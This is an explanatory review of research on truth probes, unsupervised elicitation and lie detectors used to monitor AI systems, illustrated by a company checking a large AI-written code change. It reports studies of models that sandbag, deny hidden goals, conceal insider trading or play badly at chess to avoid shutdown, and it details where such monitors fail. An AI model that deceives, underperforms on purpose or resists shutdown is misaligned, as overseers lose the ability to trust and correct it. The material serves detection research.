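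Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy with real people, for example by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. The software company could run its own small check by collecting large changes that its engineers approved but that later turned out to be faulty, leaving them out of the training data, and seeing how many the monitor catches. If the monitor approves most of them too, it has probably learned to predict the engineers' verdicts. This check covers only faults that were later discovered, so the monitor could pass it and still miss other faults that the engineers miss.

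## Do truth probes trained on simple statements work on harder claims?

A truth probe is an activation probe that scores whether a claim is true. Anyone can label a statement such as "Madrid is in Spain", so developers can easily collect thousands of reliable training examples. If a language model represents truth in much the same way across subjects, a probe trained on such statements might also work on claims that people can't check, such as the claim that a 30,000-line code change is sound.

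### Building a truth probe

Suppose the claim is "84 is larger than 61". The developers write it as a question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". These two versions are called a contrast pair. The developers run both through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, taken from a single layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation). The activations are written φ⁺ for the "Yes" version and φ⁻ for the "No" version.

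One version in each pair is true and the other is false, but the most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the developers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions, μ⁺, from each φ⁺, and the average of all the "No" versions, μ⁻, from each φ⁻. The probe's score for a claim is then

score = w · [(φ⁺ − μ⁺) − (φ⁻ − μ⁻)]

Here w is a list of weights, which researchers often call a direction.

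Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 if the whole text is true and −1 if it is false. A true claim gives φ⁺ = (5, 1) and φ⁻ = (−5, −1), while a false one gives φ⁺ = (5, −1) and φ⁻ = (−5, 1). If half of the claims are true, the average φ⁺ is (5, 0) and the average φ⁻ is (−5, 0). After these averages are subtracted, φ⁺ − φ⁻ is (0, 2) for a true claim and (0, −2) for a false one, so the last word no longer affects the difference.

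If the developers have labels, they choose w so that true claims score high and false ones score low. Logistic regression, for example, finds the weights that make the labels most probable. Some probes use the activations at the end of a plain statement instead of a contrast pair.

### Models that give wrong answers to "Bob"

A truth probe is most useful when the model's own answer is wrong. To test probes in this situation, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, so the model would say that 23 + 45 = 78 is true when "Bob" was in the prompt. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12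 sets of questions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. Bob's questions show which it learned, because there the two can differ. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues' two reporters give different answers only when the video is fake.

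The best probes trained on easy questions, which used logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained with correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The easy-trained probes therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. The same method recovered 89% when the training and test questions covered the full range of difficulty, so moving to harder questions reduced performance moderately. Recovery ranged from 92% on judging the sentiment of reviews to 40% on science questions, excluding two tasks, on capital cities and book authors, where the scores for Alice's and Bob's answers were too close together for the percentage to mean much.

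Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training distribution exceeded chance (0.5) by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. If the best layer's AUROC was 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers from the model without using any examples of them. They recorded the scores from probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores departed from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But a company would have to choose a threshold, and some hard questions might look unusual even when the model answers them truthfully.

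Mallen and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on code with known vulnerabilities might still work where a model has learned to write insecure code. Their results give the software company some reason to hope so, but the test was easier than the company's problem in two ways. First, the team had trained the models to answer hard questions correctly for Alice, so the models had recently been taught the knowledge the probes were meant to detect. Second, Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, so a probe that can distinguish the truth from Bob's answers may still fail to distinguish it from what a competent engineer would believe.

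The definition of "hard" was also loose. It meant larger numbers for arithmetic and smaller populations for questions about cities. Most of these measures predicted the models' accuracy only modestly.

### From plain statements to exam questions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. They first checked that the probes were detecting something the model had learned. On statements about animals, every probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random.

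Bao and colleagues then trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negative ones, such as "Madrid is not in France". Probes on the smallest Llama-2 models failed on all six topics. Those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, succeeded on all six. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. Their main finding is that stronger models represent truth more consistently. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes recovered more of the gap on more capable models.

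Probes trained on simple statements also worked on MMLU's exam questions and on trivia. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU questions, which is the most favourable result for easy training data in this section. Putting wrong answers to other questions earlier in the prompt made almost no difference.

The probe performed less impressively in the team's practical demonstration. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions with 55.29% accuracy. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. Out of every 100 answers, it accepted about 51 of the 55 correct ones and 29 of the 45 wrong ones. As an error monitor, it therefore caught only about 35% of wrong answers (the true positive rate) and wrongly flagged about 7% of correct ones (the false positive rate).

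Bao and colleagues also warn that their probes probably detect whether a claim is both true and widely believed, since language models learn from human writing.

### Finding truth without labels

If easy labels don't determine which feature a probe learns, developers could try using the hard cases directly, without labels. This is called unsupervised elicitation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

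CCS uses contrast pairs, and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. That term alone would let the probe answer 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives an 85% probability of "Yes" in the first case.

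CCS sorts claims into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, because swapping "true" and "false" leaves its loss unchanged. In the original tests, the team chose whichever assignment was more accurate. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It was also less affected by misleading prompts. When a prompt began with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

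A simpler unsupervised method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. Both CCS and PCA can find a feature other than truth. For example, if a prompt mentions a professor's opinion, one answer agrees with the professor and the other doesn't, so a probe that detects agreement with the professor satisfies the CCS loss just as well as one that detects truth.

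In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS and the PCA method did worse when their training data included hard questions, although training on hard cases was supposed to be their advantage. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the questions. The PCA method's recovery fell from 54% to 36%.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). Instead of fitting a probe, ICM has a model label the examples itself, and developers then fine-tune or prompt the model with those labels. It looks for a set of labels with a high value of

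U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model predicts each example's label from all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the chosen labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the method could give every example the same label, which would be easy to predict.

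Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest U.
4. It keeps the change if U has gone up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less and less often as the search goes on.

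The table shows the accuracy of models fine-tuned on different labels, with CCS probes for comparison.

| Task | Dataset labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chat reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The dataset labels for the first two tasks are the benchmark's correct answers, while each Alpaca label is one person's opinion. ICM was also about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM labels. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

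ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. ICM did no better than guessing. The software company could have a milder version of this problem if its engineers count as a fault something the model doesn't associate with bad code.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the benchmarks were easier than ICM's results suggest. On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompting with correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning a model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The consistency rules for TruthfulQA may also have revealed some answers, because they specified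 which responses had to share a label.

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and they needed correct labels to find the peak. They also note that all these tests used questions with definite answers and roughly balanced data in which no feature was more salient than truth.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

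Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed each of those favourable conditions in turn. They trained their easy-to-hard probe only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and adding other simple statements made little difference in early experiments. They compared the probe with CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, using Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They left out ICM because of its cost and instead used bootstrapping, which had produced similarly accurate labels. In bootstrapping, a model's guesses become the labelled examples in its next prompt.

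In the first set of tests, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The team added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the team instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. This is probably because the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

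This result is especially worrying for easy-to-hard probes, because the number comparisons never mention a professor. Similarly, a code change might come with a note saying that a senior engineer has approved it.

Naturally occurring features caused more problems. One test used political statements labelled separately for factual correctness and for whether they were left-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions followed it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions of all but one type of method still matched political leaning more closely. In a similar test on online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods predicted whether it was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better. Changing the question in the prompt therefore often failed to change what the methods detected.

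### When nearly all the training cases are safe

A company that wants to catch malicious code will have plenty of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones, which in theory is a problem for unsupervised probes. If every claim in the two-number example were true, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1). Subtracting them would leave a difference of (0, 0) for every claim, so the normalisation would remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

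The results on maths solutions only partly matched this prediction. CCS and PCA did much worse than usual when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that GPT-4o mini had proposed while doing system administration tasks. In the malicious sequences, the model also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The lack of malicious examples couldn't affect this probe, because it was trained only on number comparisons.

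The prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious and listed signs to look for, such as encoded text. The probe only had to detect whether "Yes" was the right answer, so it relied on the underlying model's judgement and didn't need to learn anything about malware. This may be why the same probe design reached only 0.67 on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. CCS reached 0.75 on that model with balanced data, so the model's activations contained useful information that the easy-to-hard probe missed.

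The 0.87 is encouraging, since number comparisons have little in common with malicious commands. But it comes from one dataset, and the attacks were short and fairly blatant. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, and this difference, which is unrelated to danger, could have affected the scores.

The unsupervised probes did poorly on these commands even with balanced data. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were similar in length, so a probe that detected length would do little to distinguish them.

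### When there is no right answer to find

The underlying model may be unable to judge some cases, and a good monitor should give those an uncertain score. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and opinions in between.

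They measured this with a ratio. Let G be the scores on the maths solutions and P the scores on the political opinions. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Suppose that half of the maths scores are 4 and half are −4, so their variance is 16. If the political scores are evenly split between 1 and −1, their variance is 1 and the relative confidence is 8/8.5, or 94%. If they are split between 4 and −4 like the maths scores, it is 50%.

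Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the maths and political scores had the same mean, a relative confidence of 60% would imply that the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct. CCS mostly learned to separate maths from politics.

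A probe trained with labels that counted political opinions as halfway between true and false came much closer to the ideal pattern, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to separate the two kinds of claim. The easy-to-hard probe had been trained only on statements that were definitely true or false, so it had no examples that called for an intermediate score. The software company's monitor may have the same gap in its training. Its score of 0.04 could mean that the change is sound, or that it is too complicated for the underlying model to judge.

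### Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods

An unsupervised method can find several salient features in the hard cases, and easy labels might help identify which one is truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard cases and the ordinary loss on labelled number comparisons.

They also tried ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes. The probes had either random directions or directions found by PCA, and there were 128 or 256 of them. One version weighted the probes by consensus, reversing any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the hard cases. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons, with each weight proportional to

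e^((AUROC on the easy data − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons would get about 20 times as much weight as one with an AUROC of 0.6.

Only the ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the political statements, and they didn't do the same on the online comments. When the training data was 99% or 100% safe, none of the combined methods got above an AUROC of 0.75 on the malicious commands, so adding unlabelled hard cases gave worse results than using the easy labels alone on the larger model. All the combined methods also remained overconfident about political opinions.

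Weighting probes by their easy-data results won't reliably fix the professor problem, because a probe that also responds to a professor's opinion can still do well on number comparisons. The team also tried normalising each cluster of activations separately, a method other researchers designed to reduce the effect of salient features, but it made no appreciable difference in the professor test.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned monitors, and their easy data was much less like the hard cases than it needed to be. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post says that training on easy data doesn't work that well in practice if the shift to hard data is large enough. The software company could make the shift smaller by training its probe on short code changes instead of number comparisons. It could also attach an invented endorsement to some short changes with known faults and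 check whether this affects the probe's scores.

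## Do lie detectors trained on some lies catch others?

The software company could also ask the AI that wrote the 30,000-line change whether the code is sound. The AI may know even if none of the engineers do, so the engineers would only have to find out whether it was telling the truth. A lie detector is a monitor that tries to determine this. Developers can easily create training examples by telling a model to lie about simple facts. But they have few or no examples of the kind of lie they most want to catch, in which a capable model lies on its own initiative to hide what it has done.

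Most experiments on lie detectors train them on one kind of lie and test them on another. The second kind isn't necessarily harder to detect, so these experiments often resemble a change of topic more than a move from easy cases to hard ones. Researchers have rarely varied how hard the task is.

### False statements and lies

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. If the AI calls its change sound because it has overlooked a fault, it has made an honest mistake, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might have come to believe this, or it might say it by reflex. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour.

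Some lies are much easier to label than others. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call a lie contextual if it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when an AI reports that its code passed every test just after a test failed. Anyone who reads the transcript can label this correctly. They call a lie introspective if the label depends on what the model believes, as when a model denies having a hidden goal. These lies are harder to label because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying.

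To label introspective lies, researchers often ask a model the same question with and without some pressure to lie. They treat its answer without the pressure as its belief, and count an answer under pressure that contradicts this belief as a lie. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. The *aletheia retrospective*, the research group EleutherAI's account of a lie-detection competition, points out that the definition includes cases where a model says its answer will be deceptive and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

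### From instructed lies to concealed ones

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model simple factual statements and told it to play either an honest or a dishonest person. They cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the activations just before the cut. To judge a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies in ordinary conversations.

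They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model played a stock trader who acted on an inside tip and then concealed it. In another, it deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes this setup as training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and Apollo reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at the 1% threshold.

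Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges a reply by its average token score, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues based the threshold on whole replies instead, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

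The 1% false positive rate also applies only to ordinary conversation. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, research notes from the AI Security Institute, Bloom and Cooney describe false alarms from a similar probe on a hacking exercise. The probe sometimes fired when a model, after many failed attempts, wrote code it probably knew wouldn't work. It also fired at mentions of an "incorrectly redacted" file. The probe seems to respond to errors as well as deceit, which would be a nuisance in code review, where engineers often discuss errors.

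A commenter on those notes recalls that one of Apollo's sandbagging datasets raised the probe's scores for both honest and deceptive replies. A threshold set using ordinary conversation could then flag a large share of the honest replies as deceptive.

### Does one kind of lie resemble another?

Other probes have transferred less well to the same kinds of test. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compared probes trained on separate data with probes trained directly on each test task. The last column shows the separately trained probe's gain over guessing (a score of 0.5) as a share of the directly trained probe's gain.

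| Test | AUROC after training on other data | AUROC after training on the test task | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 | 86% |
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 29% |

The model's activations contained information about deception in all three tests, but the transferred probes had learned a direction that captured only part of it.

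A small independent replication in 2026 found much worse transfer. It used Apollo's test data and five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on role-play, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, then tested each probe on the other two datasets. Each model's probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their training datasets, but the overall mean on the other two datasets was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would help, but developers would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that.

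This replication is weak evidence against Apollo's own probe, because it used different training data and much smaller models. The small models were also given replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model, and their activations may not have distinguished the false replies from the true ones. Even the smallest model's probe was almost perfect on sandbagging when trained on it, so it may have relied on some shortcut in the data. The role-play data is free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers, so a shortcut that worked on one could easily fail on the other.

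Lie detectors may depend more on the form of a lie than on its topic. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly detected lies about the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 for all six pairs. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template instead of anything about deception.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but they worked on only some tests of honesty. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on the true and false statements, and a probe trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on them. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed,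 but training on one kind of lie wasn't enough to find it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) matched probes to particular kinds of deception, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.797 when the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset with hindsight.

These probes were all tested on different kinds of lies from those they were trained on, so the results don't show what happens when lies of the same kind become harder to spot.

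### Training on half the kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, released in November 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. *Literature Review*, an independent summary, describes seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets differ in what the model lies about and why. In one setting, a model correctly answers a question about dangerous knowledge when the wording is harmless, but gives a wrong answer when the user seems to have a harmful purpose. The benchmark uses separate neutral questions to establish what the model believes. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether a reply was a lie in three of the settings.

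Two types of detector were unreliable across the different kinds of lie, with balanced accuracy close to 50% in many of these settings. One was a probe like Apollo's. The other asked the model follow-up questions and used the probabilities of its yes-or-no answers.

A possible explanation is that developers often train detectors on off-policy lies, which people or other models wrote. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, using lies the models themselves had told. In one setting, a system prompt warned a chess-playing model that it would be shut down if its rating went above 1,200, and the model chose bad moves. In another, a star marked one answer to a multiple-choice question. Models sometimes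 chose the starred answer even though it was wrong, then justified it without mentioning the star.

The team fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer with a single letter whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training set, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the models without training them. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve transfer.

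The detectors transferred best between similar lies. Training on one task where models denied being able to do something helped detectors catch lies in the chess task, where models also pretended to lack an ability. Training on some forms of sycophancy helped detect others. But training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie were nearly useless on most sandbagging.

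Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some models couldn't have known they were lying. In the star example, the model might choose the answer because of the star but have no access to that reason when it writes its explanation. A detector built from the same model would then have nothing to find, so it might learn the typical wording of such explanations instead. They also suspect that role-play may temporarily change what a model believes.

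Qwen3-235B had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to identify lies, without fine-tuning. But it was far larger than the fine-tuned models, so this doesn't show that prompting is better than training. Fine-tuning large models gave inconclusive results, partly because there was little room to improve. Models were better at judging a transcript when the prompt asked whether another AI had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?". The software company might do better to start by prompting a large model than by fine-tuning a small one on examples of lying.

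### Lies that come from training

A company's AI might also lie because of something it learned in training, without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues compared lies of this sort with prompted ones, using four detectors:

- The Apollo-style probe averages its scores over the model's reply.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied. Its training data consists of honest answers and lies about which country a famous city is in.
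- The "Unrelated Questions" classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, then looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.
- The reasoning judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning trace, but not the instructions to lie.

For prompted lies, the team asked 31 open models trivia questions that they could answer correctly, and used 64 prompts to get them to lie through means such as pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. Every detector tended to do better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, although the questions didn't become harder as the models improved. The judge's trend probably also reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was only 53% on Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning,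 and 98% on Kimi K2.6, which does.

The team then made 13 model organisms from two models with 27 billion parameters each. One believed that every user was female. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasoned that it should use the feminine form, but it said no when a user asked whether it knew their gender. Another deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages, and denied doing so. The team kept only lies where the reasoning trace showed the hidden belief. The team also trained the probes and the classifier separately for each organism, still using prompted lies.

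| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained-in lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance (50%). Much of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the team had set using ordinary conversation. The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 82%, but it had an unfair advantage because the team used the reasoning traces to select the lies.

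Cooney and colleagues also tested whether training had caused the drop. They put the instructions about the user's gender in an ordinary model's prompt, without training the model to follow them. The Apollo-style probe and Unrelated Questions again did little better than guessing, so these detectors didn't transfer to this kind of lie even when it was prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies, so training probably caused its failure on the trained version. A detector may therefore catch a lie that a model is prompted to tell but miss the same lie from a model trained to tell it.

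### More varied training data

Newer results on similar models are much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all containing text that other models had written. Most examples ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply. Almost all the lies were contextual or contradicted well-known facts, so the labels didn't depend on the particular model. The team then tested the probes on introspective lies, which are much harder for people to label.

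This is closer to easy-to-hard generalisation than most research on lie detection. The training labels are easy to obtain and reliable, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%, while nobody could label the test cases from the transcripts alone. But lies that are hard for people to label aren't necessarily hard for a probe to detect, since the model may represent its belief clearly.

The test included seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and a new one. Each model denied having a particular hidden goal, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with hidden beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at maths. That last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of its goal without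 one.

The larger training set may not be the main reason for these better results. The team asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method needs no training on lies, yet its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The choice of test questions and the way the team asked about honesty may therefore explain part of the difference from the earlier study.

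The probes also did well on some lies that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on these statements for all but the smallest model.

The new model organism shows that such a success can be narrow. The team trained it to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked the same question, the probe caught only 2% of them. The model behaves normally with free users, and the team suggests that it may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to them. The software company could have the same problem if it questioned its AI in a setting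 unlike the one where the AI had hidden the fault.

### Detectors that rely on the conversation

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Aletheia's Quest, a contest organised by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric with $50,000 in prizes. The detectors had to catch lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, teams could use only the conversation, further questions to the model, and a smaller judge model with 9 billion parameters. In the other, they could also use the activations and output probabilities of the model being tested.

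The organisers provided two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. A simple prompted judge already had AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.970 on Iris, but only 0.526 to 0.611 on Notus. Three baseline probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644 over both datasets. EleutherAI's team built a better judge by dividing its work into steps:

1. The judge answers the user's question itself, without seeing the model's reply.
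2. It rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, then decides again with the two options in the opposite order.

This method had a mean AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the monitored model raised it to 0.945. Another team, SAIN Groningen, beat both scores on the last day with about 0.95 and 0.97. These are validation scores, and the organisers planned to base the final ranking on hidden data.

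EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a wider collection of lies. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had an AUROC significantly below 0.5 on at least one other. The team's final submission used only one such probe, and only when the conversation included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check.

The judge's success may depend on the lies being easy to check. Many lies in the development data were blatant, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, not a country. A small judge can catch this lie without any information about the other model's beliefs. It would have much more trouble with a false claim about a very long code change, because it probably couldn't check the claim itself.

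EleutherAI's team showed how much being able to answer the questions can help a judge detect lies. They chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, denying knowledge of the answer. The replies therefore contained no information about which denials were lies, but three judges still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer a question correctly predicted whether Gemma could even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. This works because language models tend to answer the same questions correctly, so it would work less well if the monitored model could answer questions that its judge could not.

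### When the task gets harder

Bloom and Cooney's notes include the only direct test of task difficulty. Their colleagues at the AI Security Institute told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate a much weaker model without giving itself away. The tasks ranged from school science to questions about computer security. The team counted an answer as sandbagging if the model normally got the question right but got it wrong under these instructions.

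They compared a prompted monitor, which read the model's answer and any written reasoning, with a probe like Apollo's. The monitor did worse on tasks where the model's normal accuracy was lower, while the probe did very well throughout. On easy questions, the monitor seemed to work out the right answer and flag the model's answer when it differed, which it couldn't do on questions that were too hard for it. The probe could detect some sign in the activations that the model was getting the answer wrong on purpose, without needing the right answer.

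This is the most encouraging result for the software company, because a probe that works like this could be useful on code that no engineer or monitor can follow. However, the instructions to sandbag may have affected the comparison. The prompted monitor wasn't shown them, but they could have left traces in the activations that the probe read. A commenter argued that the probe might be detecting the instructions rather than the decision to answer wrongly. One check would be to train a model to ignore such instructions on some questions and test whether the probe still flags its honest answers to those questions.

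The second stage tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on hacking exercises that required it to write and run code. Instructions to perform badly reduced its success rate from 46% to 26%. The prompted monitor's AUROC was 0.74, while the probe's was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on how the team combined the token scores. Monitoring is harder on complex tasks, where honest and deliberate failures can look alike. But the model, task and instructions all differed from those in the first stage, so difficulty alone may not explain the monitor's score. The second stage also had only 17 examples of sandbagging.

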